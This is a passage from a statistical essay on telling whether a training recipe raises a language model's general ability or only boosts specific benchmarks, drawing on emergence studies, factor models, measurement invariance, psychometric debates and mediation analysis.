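Snell and colleagues used this regularity to predict when abilities would emerge in larger models without fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter models, whose accuracy without fine-tuning was near chance, on different amounts of data, and extrapolated to almost no fine-tuning. Their predictions of the point of emergence were accurate to within 0.1 units of loss on all four benchmarks. They could make these predictions using about a quarter of the training compute needed to reach emergence on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two.

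The result makes any before-and-after comparison harder to interpret. Suppose accuracy stays at 25% until the loss falls below a threshold, then rises by 50 points for each further unit the loss falls, and fine-tuning moves the threshold from 2.0 to 2.2. A weak model with a loss of 2.3 gains nothing, one with a loss of 2.1 gains 5 points, and one with a loss of 1.9 gains 10 points. Fine-tuning has the same effect on all three in this example, equivalent to lowering the loss by 0.2, but an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that it works better on stronger models and not at all on the weakest.

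Snell and colleagues' formula gives the same slope to models with and without fine-tuning, so it partly assumes that fine-tuning acts as a simple shift. The shift also doesn't establish whether the improvement came from general ability or a task-specific route, because fine-tuning on one task could easily produce it without improving anything else. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out a capability that was already there. They found that fine-tuning raised the floor slightly, and they attribute most of this to trivial lessons, such as which answer is most common. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer in the training data would score 2.6%.

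Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report a related effect, that apparent emergence fades when all the models compared have had the same task training.

### Are some of the jumps real?

Several researchers reply that changing the metric does not remove every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same data and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight of these, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, it stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues used two continuous metrics, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which measures the squared error in its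 probabilities. Snell and colleagues also found emergence on MMLU and the common-sense benchmark with a continuous metric.

These results are good evidence that all-or-nothing marking is not the whole explanation, but weaker evidence that ability changes suddenly. In Du and colleagues' results, accuracy climbs gradually after the threshold. A continuous metric also need not rise linearly with ability. When a model divides its probability among four options, the correct one starts at about 25%, so even this metric has a floor and can stay nearly flat while ability improves.

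In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that the wrong options also complicate the link between ability and score. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the raw probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they divided that probability by the total probability of all the options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. The link was weaker still for accuracy, and using the Brier score did not restore it. A model can become more confident in the right answer and in a tempting wrong one at the same time, so some of the unevenness in its gains may come from the choice of wrong options.

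The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that jumps remain on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to search for emergence. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would fall below the formula's cut-off, even though the last step looks like a jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganisation of the model.

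The most persuasive reply comes from repeated training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they split into a group that succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. A smooth link function cannot easily explain this split, because the models in both groups had the same size and training data.

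However, the chance of landing in the successful group mostly rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could see either a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on luck. Similarly, if an evaluator compares one run with an intervention to one without it, the two could land in different groups by chance, and the difference would look like an effect of the intervention.

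*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, reported cases of abrupt improvement. It leaves open which changes in behaviour correspond to real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. An abrupt rise in accuracy alone does not show that the model's ability rose abruptly.

### Effects that seem to depend on scale

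Suppose a laboratory adds the same post-training step to a small model and a large one. The small model's accuracy rises from 4.7% to 11.9%, and the large model's from 37.8% to 62.2%. The large model gains more than three times as much accuracy, so the step and the model's size seem to interact. But both models gain exactly one unit of ability, so the effects of size and post-training on ability are additive.

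Equal gains in score can also hide unequal gains in ability. If the step raised the small model from 5% to 15% and the large one from 45% to 55%, both would gain 10 points. But the log-odds would rise by 1.21 for the small model and 0.40 for the large one, so the small model would have gained three times as much on the ability scale.

Some interactions hold on any scale. If an intervention raises the small model's score and lowers the large model's, no link function that always rises with ability can make these effects equal. Claims that an intervention helps one model more than another are much less reliable, because they can depend entirely on the shape of the link function.

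Ruan and colleagues fitted separate S-shaped curves to GSM8K scores with and without chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The benefit of this prompting grew markedly with model capability. The two curves also gave different weights to the underlying abilities, with general knowledge and programming mattering more when models reasoned step by step. This suggests that the technique changed which abilities the benchmark required, as well as how far along the curve the models were.

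### Uneven gains and wrong curves

The same arithmetic applies to one model on several benchmarks. Suppose its ability rises from 0 to 1, and three benchmarks have a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of 3, 0.5 and −3. Its accuracy would rise by about 7, 24 and 3 points. An evaluator who expected equal gains might attribute the larger gain on the middle benchmark to a direct effect, even though all three gains came through one ability. Unequal accuracy gains alone are therefore no evidence of a task-specific route, and any test of whether gains are proportional to loadings has to account for the curve that links ability to score.

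Correcting for this distortion requires assuming a curve that links ability to score. Once the analyst has chosen the logistic curve, only the zero point and unit of ability are arbitrary, as Takayama and Shimizu observe. But another analyst could measure ability by the odds of success instead of the log-odds, adjust the curve to match, and fit the same answers equally well. On that scale, the intervention that added one unit to both the small and the large model would multiply each model's ability by about 2.7, so the large model would gain far more. Ruan and colleagues' capability estimates raise a similar issue because they are weighted sums of benchmark accuracies and so carry over any distortion in those accuracies.

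An evaluator who assumes the wrong floor can find a direct effect where none exists. Suppose a four-option benchmark has a true floor of 25%, a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and a model's ability rises from −2 to −1. Its accuracy rises from 34% to 45%. If the evaluator assumes a floor of zero and keeps the other values, they will calculate a rise in ability of only 0.47. On a benchmark with written answers and no guessing, the same evaluator would correctly calculate a rise of 1. The model would then appear to have made an extra, task-specific gain of about half a unit on the written benchmark.

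Setting the floor at the guessing rate isn't always safe either. Zhao and colleagues reset the final layers of a small language model 80 times and continued training each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most copies scored close to 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies still failed this way and others scored at least 25%. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored about 25% or higher. A rise from 0% to 25% here would mostly reflect learning to choose one of the options, and a curve with a fixed floor of 25% has no level of ability that corresponds to a score of 0%.

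Assuming the wrong ceiling causes similar errors for strong models. If a tenth of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, the best achievable score may be about 90%. On such a benchmark, with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, a rise in ability from 3 to 4 would take accuracy from 86% to 88%. An evaluator who assumed a ceiling of 100% would calculate a rise in ability of only 0.24, and might conclude that the intervention had nearly stopped working on strong models or that the models had been specially trained for the other benchmarks. Assuming too low a ceiling makes the gain look too large. If the true ceiling is 100%, going from 85% to 89% is a rise in ability of 0.36, but an evaluator who assumed a ceiling of 90% would calculate 1.66.

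Evaluators can estimate the floor and ceiling from the data instead, but the answers may not determine them. Land and Bikel show that simpler curves absorb a low ceiling into the difficulty or discrimination, which would distort the size of later gains. Their four-parameter fits were also sometimes unstable. For one mislabelled question, the estimated ceiling was 73% from one set of starting values and about zero from another. Evaluators can guard against these problems by repeating the calculation with several plausible floors and ceilings, and distrusting any direct effect that appears under only one of them.

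## What pattern of gains should a shared ability produce?

If a training recipe raises scores only through one ability, its gain on each benchmark must be proportional to that benchmark's loading on the ability. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt prove this proportionality condition from the latent factor model and build statistical tests on it. The condition applies to scores on a scale where equal increases in ability raise the score by equal amounts, such as log-odds, but not to raw accuracy near a floor or ceiling.

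### Deriving the condition

Take a group of models that developers trained in the usual way. The factor model gives their average score on a benchmark:

average score = loading × average ability + average remainder

The same equation holds for a second group, trained with a new recipe. If the recipe works only through the ability, it changes the average ability and leaves the average remainder alone. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the remainder:

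gain = loading × rise in average ability

Dividing by the loading gives:

gain ÷ loading = rise in average ability

The right-hand side is the same for every benchmark, so the left-hand side must be too. In VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's version of the theorem, which avoids the division, the loading of A times the gain on D must equal the loading of D times the gain on A. This version also covers a benchmark with a loading of zero, which should show no gain.

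The proof assumes that two AI models with the same ability have the same expected scores, even if their training recipes, developers or release dates differ. This assumption distinguishes a structural factor model from a basic one, which only has to fit the correlations among scores.

The condition therefore holds for any two groups of models, even if nobody assigned the recipe at random. For example, developers who adopt a recipe may also have more compute. In a structural model, the extra compute also acts through the ability, so the differences between the groups remain proportional to the loadings. If they are not proportional, some difference between the groups affects scores without acting through the ability, but that difference may not be the recipe. To attribute the deviation to the recipe, an evaluator has to compare models that differ only in the recipe.

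### The two recipes again

The general and mixed recipes from the four-benchmark example give these ratios of gain to loading:

| Benchmark | Loading | General recipe | Mixed recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.50 | 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.50 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.40 ÷ 0.8 = 0.50 | 0.40 ÷ 0.8 = 0.50 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.35 ÷ 0.7 = 0.50 | 0.35 ÷ 0.7 = 0.50 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.30 ÷ 0.6 = 0.50 | 0.70 ÷ 0.6 = 1.17 |

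The general recipe satisfies the condition, but the mixed recipe violates it and so cannot have acted only through this ability. An error in D's loading alone would not explain the violation, because the loading would have to be 1.4 to bring the ratio down to 0.5, and a standardised loading in a one-factor model cannot exceed 1.

Measured gains contain chance errors. Suppose these errors are independent and each gain has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.10. The evaluator would use the gains on A, B and C to predict a gain on D of 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.04. The actual gain of 0.70 exceeds this prediction by 0.40, which is nearly four standard errors of the difference. If the direct effect had been only 0.10, the excess would have been less than one standard error, and the recipe would almost certainly have passed.

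### Testing with and without loadings

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt offer one test that uses estimated loadings and another that avoids them. The test with loadings needs at least three benchmarks, because it estimates the loadings from the correlations between benchmarks. It then looks for average scores that obey the condition and come as close as possible to the observed averages. The test statistic measures the remaining gap, with an allowance for uncertainty in the loadings. If the condition holds and the sample is large, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution, whose mean is the number of independent restrictions being tested:

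restrictions = (benchmarks − 1) × (groups of models − 1)

Four benchmarks and two groups give three restrictions. If those restrictions hold, a test statistic of about 3 would be unremarkable, and one above 7.8 would occur only 5% of the time.

Like factor analysis, this test can give wrong results when remainders are correlated. For example, if C and D share an answer format, the test may overestimate their loadings and reject a recipe that works entirely through the ability.

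The test without loadings needs at least two benchmarks and three groups of models. In a structural model, each recipe's gains are the same list of loadings multiplied by a number specific to that recipe, so one recipe's gains must be a constant multiple of another's. The mixed recipe's gains are not a constant multiple of the general recipe's, because they are 1, 1, 1 and 2.33 times as large on A to D. The number of restrictions is (benchmarks − 1) × (groups − 2), so four benchmarks and three groups give three restrictions.

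Without loadings, the test can miss task-specific gains. If two recipes both included drills for D, in the same proportion to their general effects, one recipe's gains would be an exact multiple of the other's. The recipes would pass this test but could still fail the one with loadings.

### A questionnaire that fails

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied both tests to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, in which people rate their agreement with five statements from 1 to 7. Psychologists regard it as a good scale, partly because a single factor seems to explain much of the variation in the answers. Kim and colleagues had found that people in the top third on this scale were 0.74 times as likely to die over the next four years as people in the bottom third. When the statements were analyzed individually, this ratio was between 0.72 and 0.85 for four of them. For the fifth, "If I could live my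 life over, I would change almost nothing", it was 0.98, or almost no difference.

The theorem applies to any variable, so death can take the place of a treatment. If a single underlying satisfaction explains the link with mortality, the difference in earlier answers between people who died and people who survived, divided by each statement's loading, should be the same for every statement. Among 12,135 people with complete records, the test with loadings gave a statistic of 57.25 for four restrictions. If the differences were the same, a statistic that large would occur by chance about once in 90 billion samples. For the test without loadings, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt divided 10,362 people into four groups by survival and earlier exercise, and got a statistic of 141.73 for eight restrictions.

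VanderWeele and Vansteelandt do not conclude that the scale is bad. They argue that whether a lack of regret belongs in life satisfaction is a question about the concept. Dropping the fifth statement might let the other four pass the test when the outcome is mortality, but they could still fail with another outcome or treatment. They recommend examining a scale's items one at a time until the scale has passed with many outcomes and treatments.

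With more than 10,000 people, a study can detect even small departures from proportionality. In a study of a training recipe, each trained model takes the place of a person, and a laboratory may have only one or two models per recipe. The laboratory can still calculate how much each gain might have varied with a different sample of questions, but this calculation leaves out the variation between training runs. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, that variation was large enough that some runs of the same recipe succeeded and others failed.

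### An experiment that passes

An experiment offers another way to estimate loadings. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (Fu and Green, 2025) shows that if a treatment acts only through the latent variable, the ratio of its effects on two measures equals the ratio of their loadings. The correlations among the measures provide a separate estimate of the same ratio, and if the two estimates disagree, at least one assumption is wrong. In the example, the correlations imply that D's loading is 0.67 times A's. The ratio of D's gain to A's is also 0.67 (0.30 ÷ 0.45) under the general recipe, but it is 1.56 under the mixed recipe.

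Fu and Green also compare two models of the whole experiment, one in which the treatment acts through a single latent outcome and one in which it has a separate effect on each measure. The model with separate effects always fits at least as well as the other, so they test whether it fits better by more than chance would explain.

Fu and Green tried this on an experiment by Kalla and Broockman, in which canvassers talked to people door to door about immigrants. The full conversation included a non-judgmental exchange of stories, and an abbreviated version left it out. Among the 1,578 people in the analysis, the full conversation raised a measure of attitudes by 0.418 and a measure of policy views by 0.689, a ratio of 1.65. The abbreviated version raised them by 0.088 and 0.143, a ratio of 1.63. In the model with one latent outcome, the loading of policy views was 1.55 times that of attitudes.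 Comparing this model with one that allowed separate effects gave a p-value of 0.98, so there was no reason to prefer separate effects.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the abbreviated conversation's effect on policy views has a standard error of 0.196, and the data are consistent with any effect from −0.24 to 0.53. Many treatments with moderate direct effects would also have passed this test.

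Fu and Green warn against standardising scores, because the unit then depends on the sample. Benchmark loadings and gains therefore have to be in the same units. If an evaluator takes loadings from a leaderboard with a wide spread of models, but standardises the gains by the narrower spread of the laboratory's own models, the ratio of gain to loading will be off by a different factor on each benchmark.

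### More than one ability

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt extend the theorem to several latent variables. With two abilities, the gain on each benchmark becomes:

gain = first loading × rise in first ability + second loading × rise in second ability

In the language of vectors, which are lists of numbers, the vector of gains must be a weighted sum of the loading vectors, with one weight for each ability. Suppose four new benchmarks depend on reading and calculation, and a recipe raises reading by 0.5 and calculation by 0.2:

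| Benchmark | Reading loading | Calculation loading | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| S | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

These gains are not proportional to either column of loadings, but they are consistent with a rise in both abilities. The gain on P alone determines the rise in reading, and the gain on S alone determines the rise in calculation, so only the gains on Q and R can test this explanation.

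In general, the number of restrictions on the gains from each intervention equals the number of benchmarks minus the number of abilities. Jin and colleagues' analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard has six benchmarks and three abilities, which leaves three restrictions. Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks and three factors would leave 24. With as many abilities as benchmarks, any set of gains would fit, so the gains couldn't test the hypothesis of shared abilities.

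The choice of rotation makes factors hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect the conclusion here, because weighted sums of the rotated factors can produce exactly the same gains, only with different weights.

The number of abilities matters, and an analyst can sometimes make a failed test pass by adding another. If the analyst adds a programming ability on which C and D load equally, the mixed recipe still fails, because D gained 0.40 more than general ability predicts and C gained nothing extra. An ability that only D requires would fit the result, but it would fit any other gain on D too, so it would be equivalent to a direct effect on D.

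### What a pass or a failure establishes

A recipe may pass even if its gains come from direct effects. The drill recipe has a ratio of 0.5 on all four benchmarks, and only a further benchmark such as E, where its ratio would be zero, could reveal this.

Such a coincidence becomes less likely as more tests with different treatments and outcomes fail to reject the structural model. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt say that many such results might give one reason to believe that the model holds approximately. Even then, the results would not distinguish a single ability from many small skills that training improves together, as in Thomson's sampling model.

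A failure establishes that the single-ability structural model is wrong, provided that the loadings and the scale are right, but not what should replace it. The mixed recipe's results would look the same in each of the following cases:

- Ability rose by 0.5, and the recipe directly added 0.40 to D.
- Ability rose by 1.17, and the recipe directly lowered A, B and C by 0.60, 0.53 and 0.47, perhaps because the models forgot how to handle those tasks.
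- Ability rose by 0.5, and so did a second ability that only D requires.

The first explanation is simpler, but the gains alone do not rule out the second. The failure could also be spurious if the loadings came from models derived from a different base model.

Under mutualism, gains could fail the test without being narrow. In the earlier example, training in mathematics raised mathematics twice as much as programming, although both had the same loading. The test would reject a single route, even though the training also improved programming.

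### Measurement invariance

Psychologists often approach the same problem by asking whether a test works in the same way in different groups. Their model adds an intercept, the expected score of someone at the average ability:

expected score = intercept + loading × ability

Measurement invariance means this equation is the same in every group compared. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of an eight-item health questionnaire, describes the usual sequence of checks. Configural invariance requires the same number of factors, measured by the same items, in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well.

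In the four-benchmark example, the mixed recipe breaks scalar invariance because its direct effect raises D's intercept from 0 to 0.40, but it leaves the loadings unchanged. A different recipe might change the loadings too, for instance by teaching a trick that makes reasoning unnecessary on D. Scores on D would then depend less on reasoning ability. Comparing average gains could miss this change, but a full test of invariance could detect it if each group had enough models to estimate loadings separately.

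Fu and Green ran this kind of check on the canvassing experiment by comparing a model with the same loadings and error variances in all three groups with one in which these could differ. The p-value was 0.171, which they read as a possible concern but not a decisive one.

A test can reject invariance even when the differences are small. *Cognitive dedifferentiation in later life* reports on the Lothian Birth Cohort 1936, a group of Scots who took the same 13 cognitive tests several times in old age. A formal test rejected the hypothesis that loadings on general ability were equal from one wave of testing to the next. But the sets of loadings scored above 0.97 on a measure of similarity where 1 is a perfect match. An evaluator could probably use one wave's loadings to interpret another's gains without much error.

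### Does schooling raise general intelligence?

Ritchie and colleagues used the same cohort to compare their three accounts of schooling. The 1,091 participants had taken ten cognitive tests at about age 70, and most had taken an intelligence test at 11, before they differed much in years of schooling. In all three models, the researchers controlled for the score at 11 to test whether people with more schooling did better than their childhood scores predicted.

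The model in which schooling affects test scores only directly, rather than through general intelligence, fitted best. It had seven direct effects, with weights from 0.06 to 0.15. In the model where schooling acts only through general intelligence, the path from schooling to intelligence had a weight of 0.15. In the model with both routes, that path had a weight of 0.14, and there were direct effects on two tests, 0.08 for memory of stories and 0.06 for matching symbols to digits. On an index that penalises extra paths (lower is better), the model with only direct effects scored 53,496, the model with both routes 53,506, and the model with only the general route 53,515.

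Ritchie and colleagues conclude that schooling improves specific skills and not general intelligence, but their comparison supports a weaker claim. A model with direct paths from schooling to all ten tests can reproduce any set of gains, including proportional ones. Its better fit therefore shows only that the gains were not proportional to the tests' loadings on general intelligence, which could still have risen along with specific skills.

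Better evidence comes from the three tests on which schooling had no detectable direct effect: recalling digits backwards, reordering letters and numbers, and remembering positions in space. All three draw on general intelligence, so if schooling had raised it, scores on these tests should have risen too, unless schooling also directly lowered each score by about the same amount. With a path of 0.15 from schooling to general intelligence, a test with a loading of 0.6 would have gained 0.09. That was probably large enough to detect, since Ritchie and colleagues found a direct effect of 0.06 on another test.

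The result is still not very secure. The three models were almost indistinguishable on measures of absolute fit. When Ritchie and colleagues instead adjusted each test separately for the score at 11, the model with only direct effects beat the one with both routes by less than 2 points on the same index. They also had only one test from childhood, and they acknowledge that schooling might have raised general intelligence in early adulthood but that the effect faded before participants reached 70.

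Broad gains alone don't show that a general ability improved, because direct effects can also reach every test. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob) combined 142 estimates from over 600,000 people and found that an additional year of education raised scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points, with gains in every broad category of ability that researchers had studied. All three models could produce that pattern. Identifying the general route requires comparing the relative sizes of the gains with the loadings.

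The interpretation also depends on whether general intelligence causes narrower abilities or, as in mutualism, only summarizes them. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that if it only summarizes them, the lack of a direct effect of education on general intelligence in these models is unsurprising.

### Gains between generations

Average scores on intelligence tests rose over the twentieth century (the Flynn effect). As with successive generations of language models, this raises the question of whether the later group became more able or got better at particular tests. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined five data sets in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* Three were Dutch, including adult intelligence test scores from 1967 and 1999, and two came from earlier studies by other researchers.

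In their analyses, measurement invariance between generations did not hold. Only some subtests showed uniform bias, meaning that people of equal ability from different generations had expected scores that differed by the same amount at every ability level. The gains on those subtests therefore cannot come entirely from the abilities the tests were meant to measure, although part of them still might. In the benchmark example, D has this kind of bias after the mixed recipe.

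The method of correlated vectors is older and uses a simpler calculation. As Armstrong and Woodley (2013) describe it, researchers correlate the size of an effect on each test with that test's loading on general intelligence. They treat a high positive correlation as a sign that the effect is on general intelligence. Armstrong and Woodley cite results from this method as evidence that the Flynn effect is not a gain in general intelligence.

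The correlation between gains and loadings is a poor substitute for checking that they are proportional. Suppose a training recipe raises general ability by 0.5 and also adds 0.20 directly to each of A, B, C and D. The gains are 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, which correlate perfectly with the loadings. But the ratios of gain to loading range from 0.72 to 0.83, and more than a third of the total gain does not come from the general ability.

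The mixed recipe leads to the opposite mistake. Its gains have a correlation of −0.58 with the loadings, so a researcher using this method would conclude that the recipe does not act on general ability. But 1.50 of the 1.90 total gain, or 79%, passes through that ability. One large direct effect on a benchmark with a low loading is enough to reverse the sign of the correlation. If all the loadings were similar, chance errors could also reverse it.

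The method is even less reliable for individual questions. In *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores* (2017), Wicherts replaced the second group's answers to a reasoning test with answers to 60 questions about anxiety and anger, or about personality. The method still indicated that the groups differed in general intelligence, even though the second group's questions did not measure intelligence.

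Wicherts explains in *Ignoring psychometric problems in the study of group differences* that the method fits a straight line to curved relationships. It also replaces each question's loading with the question's correlation with the total score, which necessarily changes with a group's ability. Both problems would affect benchmark questions. A question that models answer correctly about half the time tends to show a large gain from any rise in ability and a high correlation with the total score, because the curve relating ability to the chance of a correct answer is steep there. Very easy and very hard questions tend to show little of either. The gains can therefore correlate with the total-score correlations for reasons unrelated to how the recipe works.

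Te Nijenhuis and van den Hoek replied in *Analysing group differences in intelligence* that Wicherts had attacked a straw man by ignoring a version of the method that combines many studies and corrects for statistical errors. Wicherts answered in *This (method) is (not) fine* that correcting for sampling error and unreliable measurement cannot repair the method. His argument is stronger, because removing noise from a correlation does not help if the curves themselves produce the correlation. His criticism of item scores does not fully apply to whole tests, because their scores are closer to a straight-line function of ability, but the problems with A to D remain.

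### Effects on single questions

Direct effects can also differ between the questions in one benchmark. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, estimate such effects with an extension of item response theory. Translated to right-or-wrong benchmark questions, their model is:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability + easiness of the question + question's own effect, if the model had the training

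Training may also raise ability. In the model, that rise is the effect on the average question, and each question's own effect is its deviation from this average. If these effects differ between questions, the training has violated measurement invariance.

Gilbert and colleagues applied the method to 24 trials of SSRI antidepressants, using ratings of 5,313 patients on 17 symptoms of depression after six weeks. The drugs reduced depression on average, but their effects varied across symptoms, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the average effect. Most of this variation arose because the drugs had larger effects on six core symptoms, including low mood and guilt, than on the others, such as insomnia and weight loss.

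This variation could appear even if the drugs act only on depression itself. The model gives every symptom the same loading, but low mood may be more closely tied to the severity of depression than insomnia is. If so, such a drug should improve low mood more. To distinguish this from a direct effect on symptoms, the analyst would have to let the loadings differ and check whether the drug's effects are proportional to them.

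Variation in gains between questions matters even when an evaluator wants only the average gain. A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its designers might have written, so if training improves performance on some questions far more than on others, a different sample could give quite a different average. In simulations, Gilbert and colleagues found that ignoring this variation could make standard errors up to 50% too small.

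A treatment can appear to work better for some groups than for others when its effects are correlated with the difficulty of the questions. Suppose a post-training step helps mainly with easy questions, and its effect on any given question is the same for every model. A weak model's score rises noticeably because it was still getting many of the easy questions wrong, while a strong model gains little because it already answered them correctly. An evaluator who looked only at total scores would conclude that the step works better on weak models, even though its effect varies only between questions.

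## Can the routes be separated when the ability is estimated from the same scores?

Evaluators can use the proportionality condition to show that a training recipe did not act through one ability alone, but not to work out how much of each gain came through each of the two routes. Statisticians use mediation analysis for that, but they developed it mainly for mediators that researchers can measure, such as blood pressure in a trial of a heart disease treatment. Evaluators instead have to estimate a model's ability from benchmark scores, which are also the outcomes they want to explain.

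### Defining the two effects

Mediation analysis compares the scores a model would get under different hypothetical conditions. Let score(recipe, ability) be a model's score on one benchmark if developers train it with a given recipe and its ability has a given value. The old ability is the one the model would have after the old recipe, and the new ability is the one it would have after the new recipe. Averaged over models, the two effects are:

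direct effect = score(new recipe, old ability) − score(old recipe, old ability)

indirect effect = score(new recipe, new ability) − score(new recipe, old ability)

Statisticians call these direct and indirect effects natural because each model's ability is set to what it would have been under one of the recipes. The two effects add up to the total gain. Under the mixed recipe, an average model's score on D rises from 0 to 0.70. With the mixed recipe but its old ability, the model would score 0.40, so the direct effect is 0.40 and the indirect effect is the remaining 0.30.

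*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) also sets out an alternative split, which measures the direct effect at the new ability and the indirect effect under the old recipe. The two splits differ if a recipe changes how much ability affects the score. Suppose a recipe adds 0.40 to D for a model of average ability and teaches a trick that lowers D's loading from 0.6 to 0.2. If ability rises from 0 to 0.5, the score on D rises from 0 to 0.50. At the old ability, the direct effect is 0.40, which leaves 0.10 for the indirect effect. At the new ability, the direct effect is 0.20, which leaves 0.30. Both splits are correct, so an evaluator has to say which one they are reporting.

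### Assumptions when the ability is observed

Suppose for now that an evaluator could observe each model's ability. They still couldn't observe the score with the new recipe and the old ability, because the new recipe changes the ability too. They would have to estimate it by finding the average score on D at each level of ability among models trained with the new recipe, then weighting those averages by how common each level is among models trained with the old recipe.

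This calculation is valid only under certain assumptions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists four, of which three rule out hidden common causes:

- Nothing unmeasured affects both the recipe and the score. A laboratory that adopts the recipe might also pay people to write exercises like D's.
- Nothing unmeasured affects both the recipe and the ability. A laboratory that adopts the recipe might also have more compute.
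- Nothing unmeasured affects both the ability and the score. A larger collection of training text might make a model more able and also contain more exercises like D's.

Assigning the recipe to training runs at random removes common causes of the recipe and any other variable, but not common causes of ability and score, because nobody assigns ability. Similarly, Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Treatments and Latent Confounders* that even in a randomised trial, diet, habits and genes may affect both blood pressure and heart disease.

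*Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* (2018) adds that the treatment must not create a common cause of this kind. A recipe that taught models to write longer reasoning would violate this condition if longer reasoning both improved general ability and suited D's format. The groups must also overlap in ability. If every model trained with the new recipe is more able than every model trained with the old one, there are no data on what the new recipe does at the old level of ability.

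The remaining assumption is cross-world independence. It requires that, among models with the same measured background, the score a model would get with the new recipe at any given ability is independent of the ability it would have had after the old recipe. This could fail if lucky starting values made some runs more able under the old recipe and also quicker to learn D's exercises. Because each run uses only one recipe, the assumption concerns two worlds that cannot both occur. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, no physical experiment can guarantee it. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) describes a practical case where it fails even though the treatment creates no common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

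Language models allow a partial check that is impossible with people. A laboratory can train twin models from the same starting values, one with each recipe, and observe both abilities. If, among models of equal ability trained with the new recipe, those with more able twins did better on D, that would be evidence against the assumption. But the laboratory still couldn't give a model trained with the new recipe its twin's ability and see how it scored.

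The assumption is harmless in the four-benchmark example, where the loading on D and the direct effect are the same for every model. It matters when drills help some models more than others. An evaluator who doubts the assumption can calculate bounds on the effects, an approach Andrews and Didelez review. Another option is to redefine the effects, for example by giving each model an ability drawn at random from those the old recipe produces, which leaves the formulas unchanged.

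### Using the same scores twice

In practice, the evaluator has only the scores. Dividing the mixed recipe's average gain by the mean loading gives a rise in ability of 0.63 instead of 0.50, because the average includes the benefit of drilling D. The evaluator would therefore attribute 0.6 × 0.63 = 0.38 of D's gain to ability and estimate a direct effect on D of 0.32 instead of 0.40.

The same calculation gives direct effects of −0.12, −0.11 and −0.09 on A, B and C, although the recipe had no direct effect on them. The four estimates add up to zero, as they would for any recipe, because of how the evaluator calculated the rise in ability. An evaluator using this method could therefore never find that a recipe directly improved every benchmark.

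Leaving D out of the ability estimate solves the problem here. The gains on A, B and C average 0.40 and their loadings average 0.80, so the rise in ability is 0.50, and the direct effect on D is 0.40. But the evaluator doesn't know in advance which benchmark to leave out. Leaving out A instead gives a rise of 0.69 and a direct effect on A of −0.17, because D is still in the estimate. According to Fu and Green, an estimate that changes when researchers add or remove a measure is a symptom of faulty measurement. Dropping D changes this estimate far more than dropping any other benchmark does.

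Using more benchmarks reduces the problem. If D were one of 40 with the same mean loading, its direct effect would raise the ability estimate by only 0.013. Weighting the benchmarks can reduce or increase the error, depending on which one was drilled. Fu and Green divide each measure by its loading, then weight it in proportion to its squared loading divided by its error variance. This is the most precise method if there are no direct effects. In the example, D gets only 7% of the weight, so the estimated rise in ability is 0.55. If the recipe had drilled A instead, A would get 56% of the weight and the estimate would be 0.75.

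### One number that the scores leave open

Leaving D out works only because A, B and C have no direct effects, and the evaluator cannot tell from the scores that they have none. Psychometricians, who study mental tests, have the same problem when they compare groups of people. They call a failure of measurement invariance in a single question differential item functioning (DIF). A training recipe's direct effect is DIF between models trained with and without the recipe.

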